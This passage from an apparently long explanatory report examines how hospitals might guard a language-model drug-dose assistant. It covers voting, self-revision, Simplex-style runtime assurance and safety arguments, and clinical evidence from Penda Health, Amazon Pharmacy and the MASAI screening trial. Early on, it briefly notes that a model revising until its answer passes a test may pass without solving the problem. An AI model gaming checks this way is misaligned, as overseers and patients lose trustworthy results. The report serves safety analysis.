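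Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested versions of Reflexion with and without outside tools such as web search. In Reflexion, a model writes comments on its previous attempt before trying again. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by 11.2 points without tools and raised it by 7.2 points with them. On school maths problems, accuracy fell by 18.8 points without tools and rose by 3.4 points with them.

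These figures exaggerate the general difference, because Reflexion's designers meant it to use tools. Another method, Self-Refine, gained 4.7 points on HotpotQA without tools. Tools don't guarantee an improvement either. CRITIC, which also uses them, lost 9 points on the maths problems. Tie and colleagues found little benefit from extra revision in models trained to reason at length, which often check their work before answering.

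Outside feedback is reliable only if the test and its inputs are. A calculator, for instance, can't detect that someone recorded the patient's weight wrongly. If a model revises its answer until the answer passes a test, the final version may pass without solving the problem. A hospital would therefore need to reserve some checks for the final answer.

### Tasks that allow correction

Reading a patient's weight from a doctor's note resembles a step in the puzzle. There is usually one right answer, software can compare the replies exactly, and a hospital can measure the error rate on notes that people have already read. Voting can correct occasional misreadings. Converting a daily dose to an hourly pump rate has the same advantages, but ordinary code can do that without a language model.

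Drawing up a timetable for a patient's drugs is closer to the task with logical conditions. Finding a timetable that keeps certain drugs hours apart may take several attempts, but a program can quickly check each attempt against a list of rules about which drugs to separate and for how long. The system can keep revising until a timetable passes. This corrects violations of the listed rules but doesn't supply any rule missing from the list.

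The assistant has neither advantage when choosing the antibiotic dose for the child on dialysis, because its most common answer is wrong and no quick test can establish the right dose before treatment. Voting would make the error more frequent, and self-revision would have no new information to use. Repeating the question can still help detect the error, since variation between runs can prompt a referral to a pharmacist, but it cannot correct it. If the error were the same in every run, repetition would not detect it either.

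A hospital could decide when to accept a majority by running the assistant repeatedly on past cases with known answers and recording, for each type of case, how often the majority was right at each level of agreement. It could also limit the number of votes. MAKER collected 18 votes on its most difficult step, but a hospital system could stop after five or six and call a pharmacist.

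## Safety arguments for independent checkers and fallbacks

Voting and revision cannot correct a dose assistant whose most common answer is wrong. A hospital can instead use a safety argument to try to show that the rest of the system will contain the assistant's errors. A safety argument divides the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as proofs, test results or staffing records. Engineers rely on such arguments when no feasible amount of testing could establish the failure rate.

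Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why AI needs a special form of argument. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore try to place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler "guards". The usual argument has four premises:

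1. The AI component may fail.
2. Engineers can assure a simpler checker by ordinary means.
3. The checker sees every output before it takes effect.
4. A safe fallback exists for outputs the checker rejects.

If all four hold, the system can be safe even though nobody has shown that the AI itself is safe. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should move the other way. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the classification society DNV, takes a similar view in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026). He writes that an autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a dangerous course, so another part of the ship has to detect the error and intervene.

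Developers of AI assistants often call their checkers "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a report that examines whether this idea is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, extends the safety argument to the whole system and to other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. A dose checker that worked well for adults but badly for children would be a problem for both safety and equity.

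### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha described Simplex, the best-known version of this design, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarises Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program runs out of time or returns a list that is out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even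 if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program. The check would not be enough without the ban on changing items, because a list of zeros would pass it.

Sorting is an easy case because a checker can verify the answer. In flight, a computer often cannot verify that a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is for the system to accept a command if the simple controller could still regain control of the aircraft from the resulting state, and to reject it otherwise.

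Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second controller can handle.

Developers of such a system must still prove that the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs in time and works correctly despite every fault the design allows for.

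### Runtime assurance step by step

Engineers now use the term "runtime assurance" for designs that check a controller's commands during operation and change them if necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car heading for a wall breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but it may already be going too fast to stop.

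If a car is *d* metres from a wall and can brake at *a* m/s², it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With 50 metres left and braking of 8 m/s², the limit is about 28 m/s, or 102 km/h. At 126 km/h the car needs 77 metres to stop, so a checker that waited until a rule was broken would act too late.

In a typical system, the main controller, which may be a person or an AI, proposes a command many times a second. Each time, the monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle and whether the backup manoeuvre would still work from there. If the backup would work, the monitor passes the command unchanged. If not, a Simplex system switches to the backup, while a newer kind of filter calculates the permitted command closest to the one proposed. After a switch, some designs return control to the main controller as soon as the vehicle is safe, and others wait for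 a further condition.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 jets is a Simplex design of this kind. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and when waiting longer would make a crash likely, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns the use of control barrier functions, a technique behind the newer filters, on the experimental VISTA F-16.

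The safe limits come from a mathematical model of the vehicle, so the guarantee fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently from the model. Engineers can allow for wind or sensor error by requiring the backup to work under every disturbance within stated bounds, which makes the system intervene earlier.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the checker again when the main controller changes. That would be a great advantage with language models, which suppliers update often. But Hobbs and colleagues also say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

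### Do the premises hold in medicine?

A safety argument that assumes the AI may fail can still depend on how often it fails. In flight, if the backup can recover from every state the monitor allows, even a very poor AI pilot cannot fly the aircraft into the ground. A medical checker, however, will miss some wrong doses, so the AI assistant's error rate still affects how many patients are given the wrong dose.

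A safety argument for a checker has to show both that the code follows its rules and that the rules exclude dangerous decisions. A ground-collision avoidance system has one main rule, to avoid hitting the ground, and it can use physics to predict when the aircraft is about to break that rule. Code that enforces a dose range is even simpler, but the right range varies between patients, and experts may disagree about it.

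Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires more AI. They conclude that engineers have to assure the AI itself to some extent as well as guard it. A dose checker has the same problem if it needs a language model to find out from the doctor's notes that a child is on dialysis.

An aircraft's checker sits between the controls and the machinery, so every command passes through it. But an AI's advice can influence a doctor as soon as it appears on a screen, which may be a phone that the hospital doesn't control. Placing the checker in the system that accepts drug orders would also catch unsafe doses ordered on that advice. For AI that places orders itself, Pan and colleagues recommend adding independent gates that the AI cannot waive and giving it no more authority than an untrusted service account.

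The two fields differ most in their need for a fallback. A jet about to hit the ground can usually climb. Some medical devices also have a safe action available. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery, although nobody can verify that a patient will press the button sensibly. The pump can safely withhold another dose because a few more minutes of pain are less dangerous than an overdose that stops the patient's breathing. For the child with an infection, giving nothing is unsafe, so the fallback must be another treatment. Someone has to show that this treatment is acceptably safe for the patients who will receive it.

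### Comparing outputs that need not match exactly

A checker that compares two outputs also needs a rule for which differences matter. Safety-critical computers have traditionally run the same calculation two or three times and treated any difference, down to a single bit, as a fault. This doesn't work well for AI that recognises objects in camera images, because several slightly different outputs can all be correct.

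*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) proposes comparing what the outputs mean instead. The system runs the vision model two or three times, altering the image slightly each time, for instance by adding random noise. The changes affect the calculations but should not affect which objects the model finds. Two runs can reveal a disagreement, and three can also outvote a single faulty run. The method is meant to catch both hardware faults and model errors without special hardware.

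A program could decide whether two runs found the same pedestrian by comparing the boxes they drew around her. A common measure divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 9,000 square pixels and cover 11,000, which gives 0.82. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 would count these as a match, but it would also miss a fault that offset one box from the other by 30 pixels, which gives 0.54. A stricter threshold would catch that fault but cause more false alarms.

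The altered images can expose an error only if small changes to the image change the model's answer. If the model never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs, it will probably miss them in all three runs, just as repeated questioning fails to reveal errors that a language model makes consistently.

### The complete dose assistant

These parts can be combined for the 10 kg girl on dialysis who needs meropenem. The tolerances and time limits below are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own from past cases.

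1. **Inputs.** Ordinary code reads the girl's age, weight and kidney treatment from her record. It refers the case to a pharmacist if anything is missing or if the weight is implausible for her age.
2. **Two producers.** A language model reads the doctor's request and notes and recommends a drug, daily dose, route and infusion time. A conventional dosing program calculates the same items from the record. Neither sees the other's answer.
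3. **Limit checker.** A short program recalculates the hourly rate from each daily dose and rejects any dose outside the permitted range, here 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day. If it has no range for this kind of patient, it refers the case.
4. **Comparison.** The drug, route and infusion time must match, and the larger daily dose may be at most 1.2 times the smaller.
5. **Release or referral.** If every check passes, the doctor sees the language model's recommendation and decides whether to order it. Otherwise the pharmacist receives both answers, the patient's details and the reason for the referral. If the pharmacist does not reply within 30 minutes, the ward gives the starting dose in the hospital's protocol.

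With only two producers there is no majority, so the system refers disagreements instead of picking a winner. The table shows what happens in four situations:

| Situation | Language model | Dosing program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about right | 1,000 mg | 960 mg | Released |
| Language model underdoses | 400 mg | 960 mg | Referred, 400 mg is below the range |
| Both in range but far apart | 1,150 mg | 850 mg | Referred, ratio of 1.35 |
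| Notes and record both give her weight as 14 kg | 1,400 mg | 1,344 mg | Released, though her true limit is 1,200 mg |

In the last row, 14 kg is a believable weight for a two-year-old, so the input check accepts it. A nurse who weighs the child again before the first dose could find the mistake.

### How much risk remains

A wrong dose reaches the doctor if the language model makes an error and the checks miss it. The probability of this is the model's error rate multiplied by the fraction of its actual errors that the checks miss.

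Suppose the language model gets 500 of 10,000 doses wrong, an error rate of 5%. The developer tested the limit checker on planted errors, and it caught the 95% that were outside the permitted range and missed the other 5%. Multiplying the two 5% rates gives an estimate of 25 wrong doses passing in every 10,000. But 200 of the model's 500 errors are within the range, for instance because the model chose a dose for the wrong infection. The checker misses all 200, which is 40% of the real errors.

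An average over all requests is just as misleading. The checker lets a wrong dose through in 200 of 10,000 cases, or 2%. This 2% is already the remaining risk, so a developer who mistook it for the miss rate and multiplied it by the 5% error rate would predict only 10 wrong doses instead of 200.

The comparison with the dosing program lowers the risk further. If the program's dose matches the language model's in 60 of those 200 cases, 60 wrong doses get through, a probability of 5% × 40% × 30% = 0.6%. The 30% has to be estimated from the cases that the limit checker missed, because the two producers may agree more often on those errors than on obvious ones.

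A better model may make subtler errors. Suppose an update halves the errors to 250, but 160 of these are within the permitted range. The limit checker alone would let through 160 wrong doses instead of 200, a fall of only 20%. The hospital therefore has to measure the checker's miss rate again after each model update, even though the checker's code has not changed.

Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that developers can avoid measuring how two components fail together if one is so simple that it may have no faults. The probability that both fail is then at most the other component's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one has a fault. If the main component fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Developers cannot use this result to show that a dose-range checker rules out wrong doses, because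 even faultless code will accept a wrong dose within the range.

### Objections to adding more parts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and that leave little time to intervene. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more interactions. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). One of his examples is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke loose in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing a partial meltdown.

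The dose assistant limits this danger because its checkers can withhold a dose but cannot change it. They can still cause harm by delaying a correct dose. If the language model's supplier has an outage, for example, every request on every ward goes to the pharmacist at once. The hospital therefore has to test the whole system under such conditions, including whether the pharmacist can keep up.

False alarms add to that workload. If the checks refer 8% of the 9,500 correct doses, the pharmacist receives 760 correct doses along with the 440 wrong ones, so almost two in three referrals are unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance interventions as a property of runtime assurance systems. A wider tolerance in the comparison would reduce false alarms but let more wrong doses through. Trials in real clinics would need to test whether staff keep taking frequent alerts seriously.

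Sagan also warned that people may take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. A doctor may sign an order because the software and the pharmacist have checked it, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor looked closely. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving each person a separate task. For instance, the nurse could confirm the patient's weight, and the doctor could confirm that the dialysis machine is still running.

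Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks. With the limit checker alone, 200 wrong doses passed in 10,000 requests, and adding the comparison reduced this to 60. If the hospital then felt safe using the assistant for 40,000 requests, 240 would pass at the same rate. That might still be an improvement if doctors had been making more errors on the additional requests, but the hospital would need to know the doctors' error rate to tell.

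None of these objections shows that redundancy usually does more harm than good. But the replies to them depend on facts about staffing, workload and behaviour, so a safety argument that covers only the software is incomplete.

### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy. It also sets no limit on how often two answers may differ.

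These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A dose assistant would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

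Functional-safety standards give more guidance on how to build such systems. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, development must be more rigorous where a failure would have worse consequences. Sha describes an autopilot certified to the highest level, A, under the previous version of the standard. It takes commands from guidance software too complex to certify above level C, so the autopilot has to remain safe whatever commands it receives. ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft, and UL 4600 calls for a safety case for autonomous products. For medical devices, ISO 14971 ranks protective measures such as a dose checker above warnings but below a design that removes the hazard.

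Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a safety function that operates only occasionally must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands to reach the lowest of four levels, and on fewer than 1 in 10,000 to reach the highest. Developers who use redundant hardware must also account for common-cause failures. The standard wasn't written for drug advice, but its targets are useful for comparison. In the example above, the limit checker and the comparison together miss 60 of 500 wrong doses, or 12%, which is too many for even the lowest level.

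## Clinical trials and field studies of AI as a second check

Clinical studies can test whether staff heed a warning, but in most of them a person makes the decision and an AI checks it, the reverse of the roles in the dose assistant. If an AI checker cuts clinicians' errors by 13%, that figure depends on which mistakes clinicians make and how often they accept a correction. It does not measure how many of an AI's own errors a rule, a second model or a repeated question would catch.

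### A traffic light for clinicians in Nairobi

Two large studies took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the software that checks their work.

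The record of each visit has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever an officer fills in one of these and moves on, AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

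Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to relax the rules on incomplete medical histories, because early versions raised so many red alerts that officers might have started to ignore them.

### Fewer rated errors

In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The paper reports 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used the AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

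The main comparison began on 1 March, after a month of training and repairs. The last two columns follow from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error:

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
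| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The alerts had little effect on their own. At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among officers with access and stayed at about 40% among the rest. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI, a difference that chance could explain. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and Penda's management of the officers.

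OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, had a large part in the study. The company says in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that it paid for the research and advised on the tool's development. It also selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Of the paper's 18 authors, seven worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters protects against one kind of bias, but an independent replication would still be useful.

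Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes started four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients across all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

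The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know the patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with AI were an estimated 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes both a 45% reduction in the odds and an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

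The raw percentages lean slightly against the AI, while the adjusted ratio leans in its favour. This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. In the following invented example, the AI reduces failures by a fifth in both clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 112 of 3,500 (3.2%) |
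| Both | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 124 of 5,000 (2.5%) |

Clinic B has the higher failure rate for a reason other than the AI, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and it supplies most of the AI group. Pooling the clinics therefore makes the AI look harmful, even though patients within each clinic do better with it.

The study's groups were split very unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. This imbalance is a likely reason for the reversal, but readers cannot confirm it because the paper does not give failure rates by clinic. The adjusted figure is still the fairer comparison, but it is easy to misreport. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described it as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although it added that the decrease was not statistically significant. A reader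 could conclude that a smaller share of patients in the AI group had treatment failures, when the raw share was slightly higher.

The trial was large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

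Earlier use of the software may also have narrowed the gap. Penda introduced its first version in February 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with access, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If those habits lasted, the software had already partly trained the trial's comparison group.

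### What officers did with red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe. They also judged whether each officer's decision to follow the alert or not was clinically justified:

| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
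| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed in part | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| All | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Officers fully followed only a fifth of the alerts and did not follow almost a quarter at all. They most often took some of the advice, and the panel usually judged that decision unjustified. These 716 decisions are not a count of harmed patients. The panel judged from records, while the officer had met the patient, who might have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. Even so, most alerts were sound, and most responses fell short of what the panel wanted.

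### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer harmed patients

Most of the errors that physicians rated in the 2025 study cannot have done lasting harm. The physicians judged that more than half of the visits without AI included a treatment error, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does.

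If 2% of treatment errors lead to treatment failure, preventing an error in about 7 of every 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, would prevent only 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. With a baseline failure rate of 2% among patients, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The Kenyan trial would almost certainly have missed a benefit of this size, so one could still exist.

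Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, because the raters saw only the record. An officer who listened to a patient's chest but did not record it could receive a poor score, and an alert prompting the officer to record it would remove the error without changing the patient's care. By the end of the study, notes were typically 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. When language models rated the same visits, the reduction in treatment errors was larger than in the physicians' ratings (22% for GPT-4.1, against 13%). Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also been prompting the officers as they wrote.

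The randomised trial had similar results. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel judged treatment plans better with AI. But among patients with a fever, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI and 79% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The ratings are uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit in the 2025 study, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients' reactions are also a poor guide to quality. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

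### The person as the second channel

Engineers call each separate route to a decision a channel. When an AI and a clinician both consider a case, they are two redundant channels. An alert prevents an error only if the AI detects the error and the clinician then corrects it. If the AI detects 60% of errors and clinicians correct half of those, the alerts prevent 30% of all errors.

A person can add information that the AI does not have. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose she took for a cold. The AI showed a yellow alert for his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have sent the boy home without the alert, but the software could not examine him itself.

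The officer and the AI are far from independent checks, because the AI reads only what the officer writes. In three of the 12 safety reports Penda reviewed from the 2025 study, AI Consult could not have helped because the officer had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

People also tend to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because no warning appeared. AI Consult's green ticks could lead to the second mistake. The physicians in the 2025 study found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The study did not test whether a green tick made officers less careful.

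An audit of the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer pressed a button, has the most direct evidence on bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The reviewers considered some of the AI's advice harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of those, or 58%, the harmful advice appeared fully or partly in the officer's final notes. Yet when the officer's own notes contained a risk, good advice reduced it in only 118 visits, which the paper gives as 22% of the opportunities. (That figure matches 118 of the 547 visits with any risk. Counting only those in which the AI gave useful advice makes it about 25%.)

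Officers appeared more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice. Automation bias alone would not explain this, since it should make people accept good advice too. A check of the most serious cases suggests another reason. In many of them, the AI had repeated the officer's mistake instead of catching it, by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. Officers "followed" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a correction meant changing the plan, and officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits.

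The numbers are small and partly subjective. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns, and follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. But the audit gives little support for relying on a busy clinician to filter out an AI's errors.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a physician and a language model together found significantly more medication errors than either did alone. The task in that study was to look for errors, so checking for them did not interrupt a consultation.

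### A pharmacy system that can stop itself

Amazon Pharmacy's system is closer to the dose assistant because it checks the AI's own output. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns a prescriber's note into directions a patient can follow. Technicians normally type these directions, and pharmacists then verify them. When a pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a near-miss.

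The system, MEDIC, first uses fixed rules to tidy the prescriber's text. A small language model then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra instructions. Finally, ordinary code assembles these into a sentence and compares them with a drug database. MEDIC stops and suggests nothing if:

- a part conflicts with the database, such as a route that does not suit the drug
- a part has more than one value
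- there is a dose but no verb
- the frequency is missing
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose

The researchers compared MEDIC with T5, a larger language model that they had trained on 1.5 million past directions and that had no such stops. On 1,200 prescriptions, T5's suggestions contained 1.51 times as many potential near-misses as MEDIC's. But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion, T5's contained only 0.58 times as many. MEDIC had fewer potential near-misses overall because it made no suggestion for the rest.

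These ratios also give a rough estimate of how much the stops could reduce T5's errors. For every 100 potential near-misses with MEDIC, T5 had 151, with 58 on prescriptions that passed MEDIC's stops and 93 on those that did not. Putting the same stops in front of T5 would have removed about 62% of its errors but refused about a fifth of prescriptions. The estimate is imprecise because the ratios have wide intervals and Amazon rounded the 80% for confidentiality. It also assumes that technicians make no mistakes when they type the refused directions themselves, but these are the harder cases, so some of the errors would return.

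After Amazon put MEDIC into use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26 to 40%) compared with the previous system. This before-and-after comparison covered two whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the stops, and something else may have changed at the same time. Near-misses are also an imperfect measure of safety because they count only the errors that pharmacists catch. If pharmacists had begun to trust the new directions and read them less closely, near-misses would have fallen while more errors reached patients. Pais and colleagues did not measure harm to patients.

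### Deciding who gets a second reader

Breast screening has long used human redundancy. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct the second reading to the women most likely to need it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The AI in this trial analyses images and is not a language model.

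*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That makes an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which fits the reported 44% fall in reading work.

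The trial analysed 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading, with no significant rise in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, are a better sign of what screening missed. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). This showed that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than the researchers' preset margin, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

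MASAI shows that a programme can remove much of its redundancy without losing accuracy if it keeps the second reader for high-risk cases. The trial tested the AI's sorting of cases and its marks on the images together, so the results don't show which of them helped. Radiologists could see the marks, so they were not an independent check on the AI. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. One radiologist and an AI together found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin.

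How the rule sorts cases depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so under MASAI's rule both versions would have sent more than half of these cases to a single reader.

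### Isolating a check on the AI's own output

Neither the Penda studies nor MASAI measures the effect of a consistency check on an AI's output. At Penda, no rule or second model examined the alerts before officers saw them. One officer complained that the software "keeps on changing the approach of management", but AI Consult runs again as the notes change, so its input may have changed too. The randomised trial set the temperature to 0.1, which should have made the alerts more repeatable, but no group used a different setting. The comparison of MEDIC with T5 comes closest to measuring the effect of a consistency check. It counted potential errors in past prescriptions.

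A trial could isolate the effect of such a check by using a silent mode like Penda's. Every doctor would use the same dose assistant, and the software would check every recommendation. Researchers would randomly split the doctors into two groups. When a dose failed the check, the software would withhold it and call a pharmacist in one group, but only record the failure in the other. Researchers could then compare outcomes for the patients whose doses had failed. This would take far fewer patients than comparing everyone, because the check makes no difference to the other patients.

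In a controlled trial, the software would sometimes record a danger without alerting anyone. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had silently logged several red alerts. To avoid this, investigators would probably have to show the most serious warnings to both groups, so the trial could measure only the effect of the less serious ones.

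## Operating records and incident reports

Operating records give error rates under real conditions, but they rarely show which part of a system, if any, produced an improvement. Amazon Pharmacy's before-and-after figures have the same limitation.

An operator can attribute prevented errors to a single component if the component logs every intervention and someone can determine what would have happened without it. For example, if a hospital's dose checker recorded every dose it withheld, and pharmacists established the right dose in each case, the hospital could count the wrong doses the checker had stopped.

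The cases below are ordered from least to most relevant to an assistant with unpredictable answers. They begin with a fighter jet whose safety system uses no AI and end with server faults that changed a language model's answers.

### A jet that takes over from its pilot

The F-16's ground-collision system, an example of runtime assurance, checks a human pilot and uses no learned model. The system predicts a crash by comparing the jet's position and velocity with a stored map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots' lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

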